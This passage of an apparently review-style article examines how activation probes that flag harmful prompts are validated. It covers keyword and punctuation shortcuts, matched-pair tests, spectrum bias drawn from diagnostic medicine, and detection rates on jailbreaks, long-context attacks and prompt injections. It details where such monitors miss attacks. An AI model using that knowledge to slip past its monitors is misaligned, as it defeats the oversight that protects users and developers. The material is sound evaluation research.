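Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation before training any probe. A study that leaves it in is especially at risk of measuring punctuation instead of intent if its probe reads the last token, because that token may be the full stop.

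### Replacing the harmful content and keeping the sentence

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran the most extensive wording tests. They trained a support vector machine, a linear-style classifier, on the last token's final-layer activations in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

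They then trained a naive Bayes classifier on the text alone, with no access to the language model. It counts n-grams, which are single words or short runs of words, and adds up how strongly each one points to the harmful or the harmless class. It ignores any grammar beyond those runs. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% on most pairs of datasets. A probe's accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't show whether it recognises intent or vocabulary. The result doesn't prove that the probes also count words, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

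Unfamiliar datasets separated the two possibilities better. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, then tested them on datasets they had not seen:

| Test set | Correct label | Share the probes classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | Harmless | 79–95% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0–31% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4–43% |

Each test set contains only one class, so the last two rows are sensitivities. One probe, on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, missed every HarmBench prompt. But these results use a fixed threshold. If a probe's scores all shift downwards on a new dataset, it can miss every harmful prompt while still ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones.

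In the most direct test, GPT-4o made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their sentence structure, so that, for example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased those prompts in a different style, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%. The content was harmless both times, so the probes were responding to the phrasing.

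Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. The rewriting instructions called for words that sounded like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the rewritten prompts may look more like disguised attacks than innocent requests. The paraphrases came from a language model, as did the Alpaca prompts used as harmless examples to train the probes. Neither feature is enough to explain why the probes raised false alarms on more than half of the rewritten prompts in every combination of model and datasets.

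Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes don't capture that understanding. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the models were asked about the original prompts, where word counts also predict harm well, and not the rewritten ones.

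### Deleting the words that give a prompt away

Another approach is to remove the most predictive words and measure how well the probe still performs. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that this reduced probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models.

An AUROC of 0.10 means that the harmless prompt gets the higher score in nine out of ten pairs, whereas a detector with no information would have an AUROC of 0.5. Reversing every score would therefore give a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.90. Llorente-Saguer does this for methods that learn without labels, flipping the sign whenever the AUROC on the test data is below 0.5. The practice is reasonable when nobody knows in advance which end of the scale is harmful, but it would have hidden this result.

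Removing a weapon word can make a harmful prompt rank below a harmless one. For example, a hypothetical word-counting probe might add 5 points for a weapon word and subtract 1 for each phrase that is common in harmless text, such as "for my class". Attackers often pad their requests with these phrases. A harmful prompt with one weapon word and three such phrases would score 2, and a harmless prompt with one such phrase and no weapon word would score −1. Without the weapon word, the harmful prompt would score −3.

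Deleting words can also delete the evidence of intent. "How do I build a bomb?" becomes "How do I build a?", and no reader could tell whether that is harmful. If every prompt lost its meaning this way, even an ideal detector would fall to 0.5. Lost evidence could therefore explain the fall from 1.0 to 0.5, but not the further fall to 0.10. For that, something in the remaining text must push the scores the wrong way.

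Researchers can measure how much evidence the deletions removed by giving the shortened prompts to readers who don't know the original labels, then recalculating the AUROC using only the prompts those readers still label correctly. They can also delete the same number of unimportant words from another copy of the prompts to see how much of the drop in AUROC comes from broken grammar. Without these two comparisons, a deletion test makes a probe look worse than it is.

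### Pairs on the same topic

Matched pairs avoid the problem because both prompts are complete and have clear labels. *The Illusion of Intent* also tests harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary, and it reports a pilot study in which training probes on such pairs made them more robust. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) covers this in much more detail.

Schwarz assembled 450 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. The main test set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs. Schwarz trained probes on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts without final punctuation. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to flag about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench prompts,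 then kept it fixed.

On a conventional test, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.996. On Twin-70 it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their thresholds, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones, with the Llama probe flagging 69 of the 70.

The probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so they detected some of the difference within pairs. However, scores also varied from one pair to the next. If the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 in one pair and 6 and 5 in another, each pair is in the right order, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. This pattern would arise if the topic set the general level of the score and the intent shifted it slightly.

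Schwarz ran text-only classifiers on the same data. They use TF-IDF, a form of word or character counting that gives rare terms more weight.

| AUROC | Conventional test | Twin-70, original training | Twin-70, trained on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Text-only classifiers | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 | 0.954–0.955 |

In the middle column, the word-count classifier fell almost to chance while the probes did not, so the activations carried information that simple word counts missed. The last column shows that better training data largely solves the ranking problem, although those probes were of different types and covered only three of the models. That column also shows a weakness in the pairs. A text-only classifier should score near 0.5 if the two requests in a pair share their wording, but it reached 0.955 after training on other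 pairs. Adding activations to the text features gave no detectable improvement. The models that wrote the pairs, or the person who selected them, must have introduced a consistent difference in the text between harmful and harmless requests. An automated judge rated the two requests as similar in form in only 72% of cases.

### False alarms on innocent biology

The same confusion affects probes that companies build for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), several of them from Anthropic, tested probes that score a conversation as it unfolds. They took 64 alarming terms from biology and had a language model place them in 12 harmless settings, including crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. A second model discarded any prompt that seemed even slightly suspicious,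 leaving 448. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this set than on the standard biology tests. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier dropped by a similar amount, so the weakness is not limited to probes.

He and colleagues blame the training objective. Training for the earlier Anthropic probe concentrates on the 16-token windows with the highest average scores, so a few striking words can decide the outcome. Their alternative averages the eight highest windows:

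s = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest window scores)

Training also penalises uneven window scores, but only for harmless conversations, to discourage sudden spikes. On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale rose from 65% to 79% with the new average, and to 82% when the penalty was added. On the 448 keyword prompts, ordinary AUROC rose much less, by 1.5 percentage points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen3.

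The overlap between neighbouring windows can explain the small gain. Each token appears in 16 windows, so one token with a very high score can raise the scores of all eight windows that the new rule averages, without evidence from anywhere else in the text. The new probe improved substantially on the main tests, but it is unclear whether it did so by learning to ignore keywords. It still raised false alarms when users asked for tips on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, and it did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms.

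### Evidence that probes read more than words

He et al. also provide some of the best evidence in favour of probes. A probe trained only on English conversations had an AUROC of 0.9966 on other languages, almost the same as one trained on many languages. They also tested probes on prompts encoded with five ciphers. The probes scored 0.57 to 0.67, not far above chance, when the model could not read a cipher, and 0.96 to 0.99, without retraining, after the model was taught to read it. The probes therefore cannot have been matching strings of letters. However, translation and encoding preserve topic as well as intent, and the harmless conversations in the language test came from ordinary chat, so a probe that detected only the topic of dangerous biology, in any language, would also have passed.

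Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used harmless prompts that were closer to the harmful ones. They came from XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos trained probes on four models and tested them only on kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. The probes' AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

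The advantage shrank when Tsatsos applied the probes to OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, known in machine learning as hard negatives. The probes' AUROC there was 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the hard negatives but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. A probe that responds to wording is most likely to raise false alarms on hard negatives.

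Llorente-Saguer reports stronger results on unfamiliar data. Across 12 small models, probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an average AUROC of 0.96 when separating HarmBench or JailbreakBench from Alpaca. The average rose to about 0.98 when the harmless prompts came from XSTest.

The second result is suspicious because hard negatives should be harder to classify. A likely reason is that the harmful collections and Alpaca are mostly commands, while most XSTest prompts are questions, so sentence form may have helped the probes. Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts but failed badly on Twin-70. Wang and colleagues' probes, by contrast, flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts. Hard negatives test a probe properly only if they resemble the harmful prompts in everything except intent.

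These experiments rule out the claim that probes only count keywords, at least for the models and probes in the translation, cipher and matched-pair tests. They suggest that a probe trained on the usual data learns to recognise dangerous-sounding topics and phrasing, and detects intent only partly unless the training data force it to distinguish intent from topic and phrasing.

### When wording is good enough

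A test can be useful without measuring what doctors care about. C-reactive protein rises with many kinds of inflammation, and doctors use it every day because they know what else can raise it. Likewise, a probe that relies on wording will work if harmful and harmless requests in deployment differ in wording as they did in the validation data. This may well be true for some kinds of harm. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for word counts alone on toxic text and jailbreaks.

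This argument depends on the traffic, which a developer can examine, and on the attackers, who can choose their words after seeing what gets through. False alarms would also fall mainly on biologists, security researchers and others who use dangerous-sounding words at work, so a low average false-positive rate could hide the fact that the service is nearly unusable for them. Such a probe does less damage as a first filter, followed by a better test, than it does when it blocks requests by itself.

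If wording alone is sufficient, the developer should justify using activations. A text-only classifier keeps working when the company replaces the language model, but a probe must be revalidated and often retrained.

### A minimum set of controls

Every validation study should include a text-only baseline trained on the same examples as the probe and tested on the same cases. In a test of probes for sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that activations added only 0.01 to 0.08 to the AUROC of word counts. But word counts can be an unfairly weak baseline when there are few training examples, because a classifier built on them cannot use words absent from those examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.90 for toxicity with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.84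 with 500. Tsatsos had only 450 prompts, which may have made the probes look better by comparison. A small pretrained text model is a stronger baseline because it already represents "murder" and "kill" as similar.

The next test uses pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with matched vocabulary. Both prompts in a pair should be on the same side of the split between training and test data, and readers who have not seen the probe's scores should confirm the labels. The study should report how many harmless prompts the probe flags at the threshold the developer intends to use, since a probe can rank the prompts within pairs well even when that threshold is useless. The study should also run the text-only baseline on the pairs. A result far above 0.5 means that the matching has failed. Testing paraphrases and translations of the same prompts checks whether the score stays stable when only the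 wording changes.

Formatting checks are the easiest to run. Researchers can train a classifier on one feature at a time, such as final punctuation, length, capital letters or whether the prompt is a question. On XSTest, Tsatsos found that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.508, so it could not explain the probes' results. Researchers need to remove any feature that scores well or balance it across the two classes.

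Finally, the researchers should shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The average AUROC over many shuffles should be 0.5. Suppose a team tests 32 layers on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and reports the best result. If the scores are meaningless, the AUROC for a single layer varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(101 / (12 × 50 × 50)) = 0.058. If the layers were independent, the best of the 32 would average about 0.62 by chance. Shuffling can reveal this kind of error and some leaks between training and test data. It cannot reveal a keyword shortcut, because it breaks the labels' link to words as well as their link to intent.

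## Easy benchmarks and real traffic: spectrum bias

A probe that responds to harm can still do much worse in deployment than in its validation study, because accuracy depends on which cases the study included. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an optimistic introduction. One of the two main faults they found was a narrow choice of patients. Almost any test looks good in a study where all the sick people are obviously sick and all the healthy people are obviously healthy.

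A sample's spectrum is its mix of easy and hard cases. Spectrum bias is the error of measuring accuracy on one spectrum and applying the figure to a population with a different one.

### How much the choice of patients matters

Two decades later, Lijmer and colleagues (1999) measured the size of the problem. They collected 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests and compared studies of the same test that differed in design. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

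DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

Studies that compared sick patients with a separate group of controls reported diagnostic odds ratios three times as high as studies that took patients from ordinary clinical practice (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, for example, has a ratio of (80/20) × (90/10) = 36. Tripling it gives 108, roughly the ratio of a test with 87% sensitivity and 94% specificity.

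Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite a later analysis of 31 meta-analyses, in which studies that did not recruit every eligible patient in turn had diagnostic odds ratios 50% higher than studies that did. Studies of severe cases and healthy controls had ratios 4.9 times as high, but only five of the 487 studies had this design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The effect is therefore probably large on average, but it can't be used as a standard correction because it depends on the test and on how extreme the chosen cases are.

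Pavlou and colleagues also give an example from the diagnosis of blood clots in the leg. When researchers recruited consecutive patients, ultrasound by emergency clinicians had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that recruited patients selectively had reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% to 100%, perhaps because they left out people who were hard to scan or whose results were ambiguous.

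American police officers examine drivers whom they suspect of taking drugs, and prosecutors cite three studies as evidence that the examination works. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) reports spectrum bias in all three. One study highlighted its results for volunteers who had taken three or six times the usual dose, although officers did worse at lower doses. Another included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested and who still looked impaired at a cursory check. An AI company would repeat the second study's mistake if it measured its probe's sensitivity on accounts it had already banned.

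### Separate gates for harmful and harmless cases

In medicine, a two-gate study recruits sick and healthy people by separate routes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. In one study, the infected patients come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a second study, everyone comes from the general population, and sensitivity is 72% and specificity 92%. Specificity is higher in the first study because few of the orthopaedic patients have the viral infections that doctors need to tell apart from bacterial ones.

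Most benchmarks for harm detectors take their harmful prompts from a collection of explicit attacks, such as AdvBench, and their harmless prompts from a collection of bland instructions, such as Alpaca. This is convenient because harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, companies seldom publish the ones they find, and researchers can label each prompt by its source alone.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 public datasets for training and testing probes. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The target condition was malicious input, broadly defined as covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the emails or documents that an agent reads. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Six contained only malicious prompts, five contained only harmless ones, and just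 six contained both. One of those six was 95% malicious.

Such a collection causes two problems. First, anything that identifies a prompt's source also predicts its label, so a detector can learn the shortcuts in wording and punctuation described earlier. Sources are easy to identify. A classifier that Fomin trained to name a prompt's dataset from the model's activations was right 89% of the time, and one that used features extracted from those activations was right 97% of the time. Second, prompts that people wrote as clear examples of an attack, or as ordinary instructions, leave out most of the borderline cases on which a detector makes its mistakes. This would be true even if every prompt had the same format.

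### One probe on nine kinds of prompt

The best public evidence on this comes from Kramár and colleagues, who tested their cyber-misuse probes on nine kinds of prompt and reported the errors separately. They also made each test set differ from the training data. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts included traffic from one Google product for training and another for testing, and the test prompts were all about coding. The researchers made the very long harmless prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens, by adding whole software repositories before or after users' coding questions. For the very long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

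The table's first four rows give the share of harmless prompts each detector flagged, and the other five give the share of attacks it missed. The selected probe is the one the researchers used in their further experiments. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the prompt.

| Test set | Similar prompts in training | Selected probe | Mean-pooled linear probe | Attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
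|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary coding | Yes | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: security questions (hard negatives) | Yes | 6.7% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless: conversations about security | Yes | 11.5% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 19.7% |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | No | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Harmful: short attacks | Yes | 8.6% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Harmful: conversations that turn malicious | Yes | 26.3% | 63.3% | 35.9% | 13.5% |
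| Harmful: very long attacks | No | 3.0% | 99.1% | 87.9% | 6.1% |
| Harmful: known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful: attacks rewritten as stories | No | 42.5% | 47.6% | 43.4% | 20.7% |

The selected probe's miss rate varies from 2.4% to 42.5%, and its false-positive rate from 0.7% to 11.5%. Whether the probe trained on similar data explains only part of this variation. It missed a quarter of the test conversations that turn malicious, even though its training data included conversations of this kind. It also caught nearly all the known jailbreaks without having trained on any.

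Some of the rates are also imprecise. Every rate for harmless conversations about security is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the set has only 61 conversations. The selected probe's 11.5% would then represent seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 22%.

### Overall accuracy as a weighted average

A detector's overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivities to each type of attack, weighted by how common each type is. The overall false-positive rate is the same kind of average over the types of harmless prompt:

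overall sensitivity = Σₖ aₖ · Seₖ

overall FPR = Σₖ hₖ · FPRₖ

Here aₖ is the share of harmful prompts that belong to type k, and hₖ is the share of harmless prompts that do. The selected probe's sensitivity is 91.4% for short attacks, 73.8% for conversations that turn malicious and 57.5% for attacks rewritten as stories. Different mixes of the three give very different results:

| Short attacks | Malicious conversations | Stories | Overall sensitivity |
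|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 86% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 74% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 66% |

The false-positive rate changes in the same way with the share of harmless prompts that are security questions:

| Ordinary coding | Security questions | Overall FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.70% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.76% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.30% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.71% |

A general chatbot might resemble the second row and a tool for security professionals the fourth. The security tool would then have about five times the chatbot's false-positive rate with the same probe.

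The mix of attacks can also change which detector is better. The selected probe misses fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash but misses more stories. If traffic contains only those two kinds of attack, the probe misses fewer overall when stories make up less than about 22% of them, and Flash misses fewer above that share. Researchers who test both detectors honestly, but on different mixes, could therefore rank them in opposite orders.

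A reader can use the formula to adapt published results to another service if the study reports each type separately. The formula assumes that the rate for each type is the same on both services, which is a safer assumption for narrow types than for broad ones. A broad type such as "short attacks" contains both easy and hard cases, and their proportions may differ between services. The formula also cannot account for types of attack that nobody has tested.

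### Very long prompts

Validating the mean-pooled linear probe only on short prompts would not have shown that it misses 99.13% of very long attacks.

The attention probe rarely flagged long prompts of any kind. It missed 88% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, so a study that reported only the false-positive rate would make it look impressive.

Kramár and colleagues found two remedies, the first of which was to change how the probe combines token scores. The probe they selected computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. It was trained only on shorter prompts but missed 3% of the very long attacks. The second remedy was to train the attention probe on long prompts, which reduced its miss rate from 88% to 1.3%. This training took 22 times the computing resources, because the activations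 of prompts with up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of the researchers' chips.

Taking the highest score brings back the problem of stray tokens. One probe of this kind caught every very long attack but flagged 82% of the very long harmless prompts. The moving average flagged only 14% of the long harmless prompts but 75% of the harmless conversations about security. Testing only long attacks would not have measured these false positives, so both probes would have looked excellent.

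### Why sensitivity and specificity can vary with prevalence

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes" when prevalence changes, but adds in parentheses that they can vary in practice. The rule is correct if harmful cases become more or less common but are otherwise unchanged. However, whatever changes the number of cases often also changes the kinds of cases that occur.

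Suppose that a million prompts include 100 harmful ones, half of them short attacks and half stories. The selected probe from Google's study would catch 74% of them. If 900 people then copy a known jailbreak from a forum, prevalence rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. The probe catches 97.6% of known jailbreaks, so its overall sensitivity rises to 95%, even though it is no better at detecting the original 100 harmful prompts.

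Usher-Smith and colleagues demonstrate a related mechanism with a simulation. Each person has a true blood sugar level, the disease is defined as a level of 7 or more, and the test measures the level with some error. Someone with a true level of 7.1 may easily test negative, but someone at 12 almost never will. If everyone's level shifts down, fewer people have the disease, and most of those who still do are only just above 7, so sensitivity falls. Specificity rises because most healthy people are now well below 7. Across the range of prevalences in the simulation, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points.

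However, the errors come from having many people near the boundary, not from prevalence. At a prevalence of 20%, the simulated test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when people's levels formed one continuous group. At the same prevalence, but with two well-separated groups, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 99%. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that the separated groups could arise in a study that finds its cases in hospital and its controls in the community, which is a two-gate design.

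Harmful intent also has a boundary region, somewhere between a textbook question about malware and a request to attack a named company. A benchmark that leaves this region empty resembles the second simulation. The pattern is weaker and less regular in real data than in the simulations. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. Prevalence on a large chatbot service may never change by a full point, so developers have more reason to monitor the mix of prompts than to adjust for prevalence.

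### Is it a bias or an effect?

Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use the phrase "spectrum bias", and Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect". In their view, a test may perform differently in different groups even when all the figures are correct. A sensitivity of 91% is a valid result for short attacks, and it becomes an error only when someone quotes it for traffic that contains other kinds of attack.

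The choice of term affects what researchers do about the variation. If the variation is real, they should measure it and report it by group. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of patients with symptoms as in studies of patients without. A doctor treating a woman with symptoms needs the first group's figure and a screening programme needs the second's, so an average of the two would not help either of them.

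The defence is weaker for a typical harm benchmark. Patients with symptoms are a real group, but no company's traffic consists of AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, so there is no population for which the result is correct. Deliberately difficult benchmarks don't match a real population either, but they understate accuracy instead of overstating it. Schwarz's probes flagged up to 99% of legitimate requests that shared a topic with attacks. That result reveals a weakness, but it is not a plausible estimate of the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

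### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers without access to traffic can still find out how much a probe depends on familiar sources by using leave-one-dataset-out testing. They train the probe on all but one of their datasets, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until every dataset has been the test set once. This is like testing a diagnostic method at a hospital that contributed no patients to its development. The more usual method is to pool the datasets and divide the prompts at random, so that the training and test sets both contain prompts from every source.

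Fomin compared the two methods on four language models, using about 105,000 prompts:

| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, leaving out each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With a random split, all four probes look almost perfect and equally good. Leaving out each dataset shows that they are neither.

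The results for single datasets are more useful because they show where a probe fails. When Fomin left emails from the former energy company Enron out of the training data, the Llama probe flagged 17.4% of them, though all count as harmless. When the training data included other Enron emails, it flagged 0.8% of those in the test set. The probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench when each was left out. Results also depended on the language model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents that use software tools, while the smaller Qwen probe caught none.

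Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a plain-language account of the same research, gives an overall false-positive rate of 6.8% on harmless data, which the company considers too high for the probe to work alone. The figure is again a weighted average. Enron emails made up about a quarter of the harmless prompts but 63% of the false alarms, and without them the rate would have been 3.4%. The probe's false-positive rate might be far higher than 6.8% in an assistant that reads office email, and would be far lower in one that answers general questions like those in the Dolly dataset, where the probe flagged 0.4%.

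Part of the fall in AUROC may come from the way Fomin calculated it. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin combined the scores from all the rounds, although each round trained a different probe. If one probe's scores are generally higher than another's, the combined ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks prompts well. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids this problem, and it also fell. The single-class datasets do not explain the whole decline either, since average accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both classes.

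Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some prompts more weight in training and balancing the classes, and none closed the gap. One remedy was to remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identified a prompt's source. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies the source therefore also seems to help detect attacks, so a developer cannot remove it without losing accuracy.

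Leave-one-dataset-out testing is useful as a warning, because if a probe fails on a new public dataset, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on traffic that nobody has examined. But the test does not estimate performance on live traffic. Its results will be too optimistic if the datasets resemble one another. They can also be too pessimistic, because holding out a dataset may remove the only training examples of a particular attack, which a developer would keep when training the final probe. The test also does not measure how well the probe detects attackers who adapt to it.

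### Sampling from real traffic

The more direct solution is to sample harmful and harmless cases together from the population where the probe will be used. In medicine, researchers usually do this by consecutive sampling, which means recruiting every eligible patient who arrives during a set period, so they can't choose whom to include. Random sampling would be better, but as Pavlou and colleagues point out, it requires a list of all eligible patients, which clinics rarely have.

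An AI company with complete logs has a list of all its conversations, so it can draw a random sample from several weeks. This is better than taking every conversation from one afternoon, when people in some countries are asleep and people in others are at work.

The sample should also keep cases where the detector fails to return a score. Pavlou and colleagues describe a comparison of ways to handle unreadable images in studies of heart scans. The AUROC was 0.93 when researchers counted unreadable scans as errors, and between 0.96 and 0.99 with more lenient methods. For a probe, such cases include prompts that are too long to process and requests that time out before the probe returns a score. A study that drops them measures how the probe would perform if these failures never happened.

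A random sample of traffic gives a good estimate of a probe's false-positive rate but a poor estimate of its sensitivity. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, 10,000 random prompts will include about ten harmful ones, which is too few to estimate how many the probe misses. Many researchers therefore combine random traffic with attacks from another source, as Kramár and colleagues did in part. Such a study can give a realistic false-positive rate, but its sensitivity estimate applies only to the kinds of attacks it included.

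### Nested case-control sampling

Some medical studies use a nested case-control design, which keeps most of the efficiency of separate groups without changing the population. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) describes the procedure. Researchers apply the reference standard to everyone in a complete group of patients with the same symptoms. They then run the index test on all the patients who have the disease and a random sample of those who don't. Because they know what fraction of the patients without the disease they sampled, they can scale the results back up to the full group.

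In their example, the full group includes 400 people without the disease, and the researchers test 160 of them, a sampling fraction of 0.4. The test is positive for 30 people with the disease and for 40 of the 160 without it. Each of those 40 represents 1/0.4 = 2.5 people, so precision is 30 / (30 + 2.5 × 40) = 23%, as it would be in the full group. Without this weighting, precision would appear to be 30/70, or 43%.

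Biesheuvel and colleagues checked the method on 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg, of whom 289 had one. They drew 100 samples at each of four ratios of cases to controls. The D-dimer blood test had a median precision of 30% at every ratio, the same as in the full group. With equal numbers of cases and controls and no weights, its precision would have been about 60%.

An ordinary case-control study cannot make this correction because nobody knows how large a population its controls represent. Its controls may also have sought care for a different reason than its cases, like the orthopaedic patients in the bacterial infection example. A nested study still selects cases and controls separately, but it draws both from the same group.

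The medical design saves money when the index test is expensive. Probes cost almost nothing to run, but the design requires an expert label for every case in the group, and those labels are expensive. The design therefore suits companies that already have a fully labelled set of traffic and want to compare several expensive detectors on it, such as large language models acting as judges.

The principle of known sampling fractions is more widely useful. Suppose that a company has a million prompts, of which 990,000 are about ordinary coding and 10,000 are about security. It randomly selects 5,000 of each for experts to label. For simplicity, suppose that all of them turn out to be harmless and that the probe flags 35 of the coding prompts and 336 of the security prompts. The unweighted false-positive rate is 371/10,000, or 3.7%. But each coding prompt in the sample represents 198 prompts in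 the traffic, while each security prompt represents two:

FPR = (35 × 198 + 336 × 2) / 1,000,000 = 0.76%

The company has learned a lot about the difficult prompts and still has a correct figure for its overall traffic. A simple random sample of 10,000 would have contained only about 100 security prompts.

### Privacy

All these designs require someone to read what users wrote. Kramár and colleagues used traffic only after personal data had been removed. This is a reasonable protection, but it can also remove evidence that a request is harmful. A request to find out where a particular person lives and when she is alone looks less alarming without the name and address. The loss is probably smaller for cyberattacks, because the technical details remain.

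Some conversations may be unavailable because, as Zenity Labs remarks, not everyone is happy to share their agents' conversations with an outside company. If hospitals and banks refuse while software firms agree, the sample will contain a lot of code but few medical or financial documents. Weighting cannot correct this, because the sample has no conversations from those hospitals and banks to weight. Asking individual users for permission creates a similar gap, and attackers are especially unlikely to agree.

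A company can reduce how many conversations people read by having software sort traffic into types, such as long prompts or questions about security, and keep only the counts. It can then combine the counts with error rates measured on synthetic prompts or on prompts from users who gave permission. This works reasonably well for the false-positive rate, because nearly all traffic is harmless, so the counts approximate the shares hₖ. The counts do not give the shares aₖ, because someone would have to identify the harmful prompts before counting their types.

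Zenity Labs suggests another way to investigate flags without reading transcripts. A second program extracts recognisable features from the model's activations, such as "requests for instructions to make explosives", and lists the ones that contributed to a flag. The list gives an investigator some idea of why the probe flagged a conversation. However, it cannot serve as the reference standard, because it comes from the same activations as the probe's score and would risk incorporation bias.

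## How rarity of harm lowers precision

People who review a probe's flags need to know its precision. Precision falls as harm becomes rarer, so even a good probe can have very low precision on live traffic.

### Bayes' rule in probabilities and in odds

Let π be the prevalence and Se the sensitivity. In a stream of N texts, πN are harmful, and the probe flags Se · πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and the probe flags FPR · (1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and gives Bayes' rule for precision:

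precision = π · Se / [π · Se + (1 − π) · FPR]

Suppose that a detector catches 79.7% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. On a million texts, it would do the following:

| Prevalence | Harmful texts | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 398,500 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 7,970 | 9,900 | 45% |
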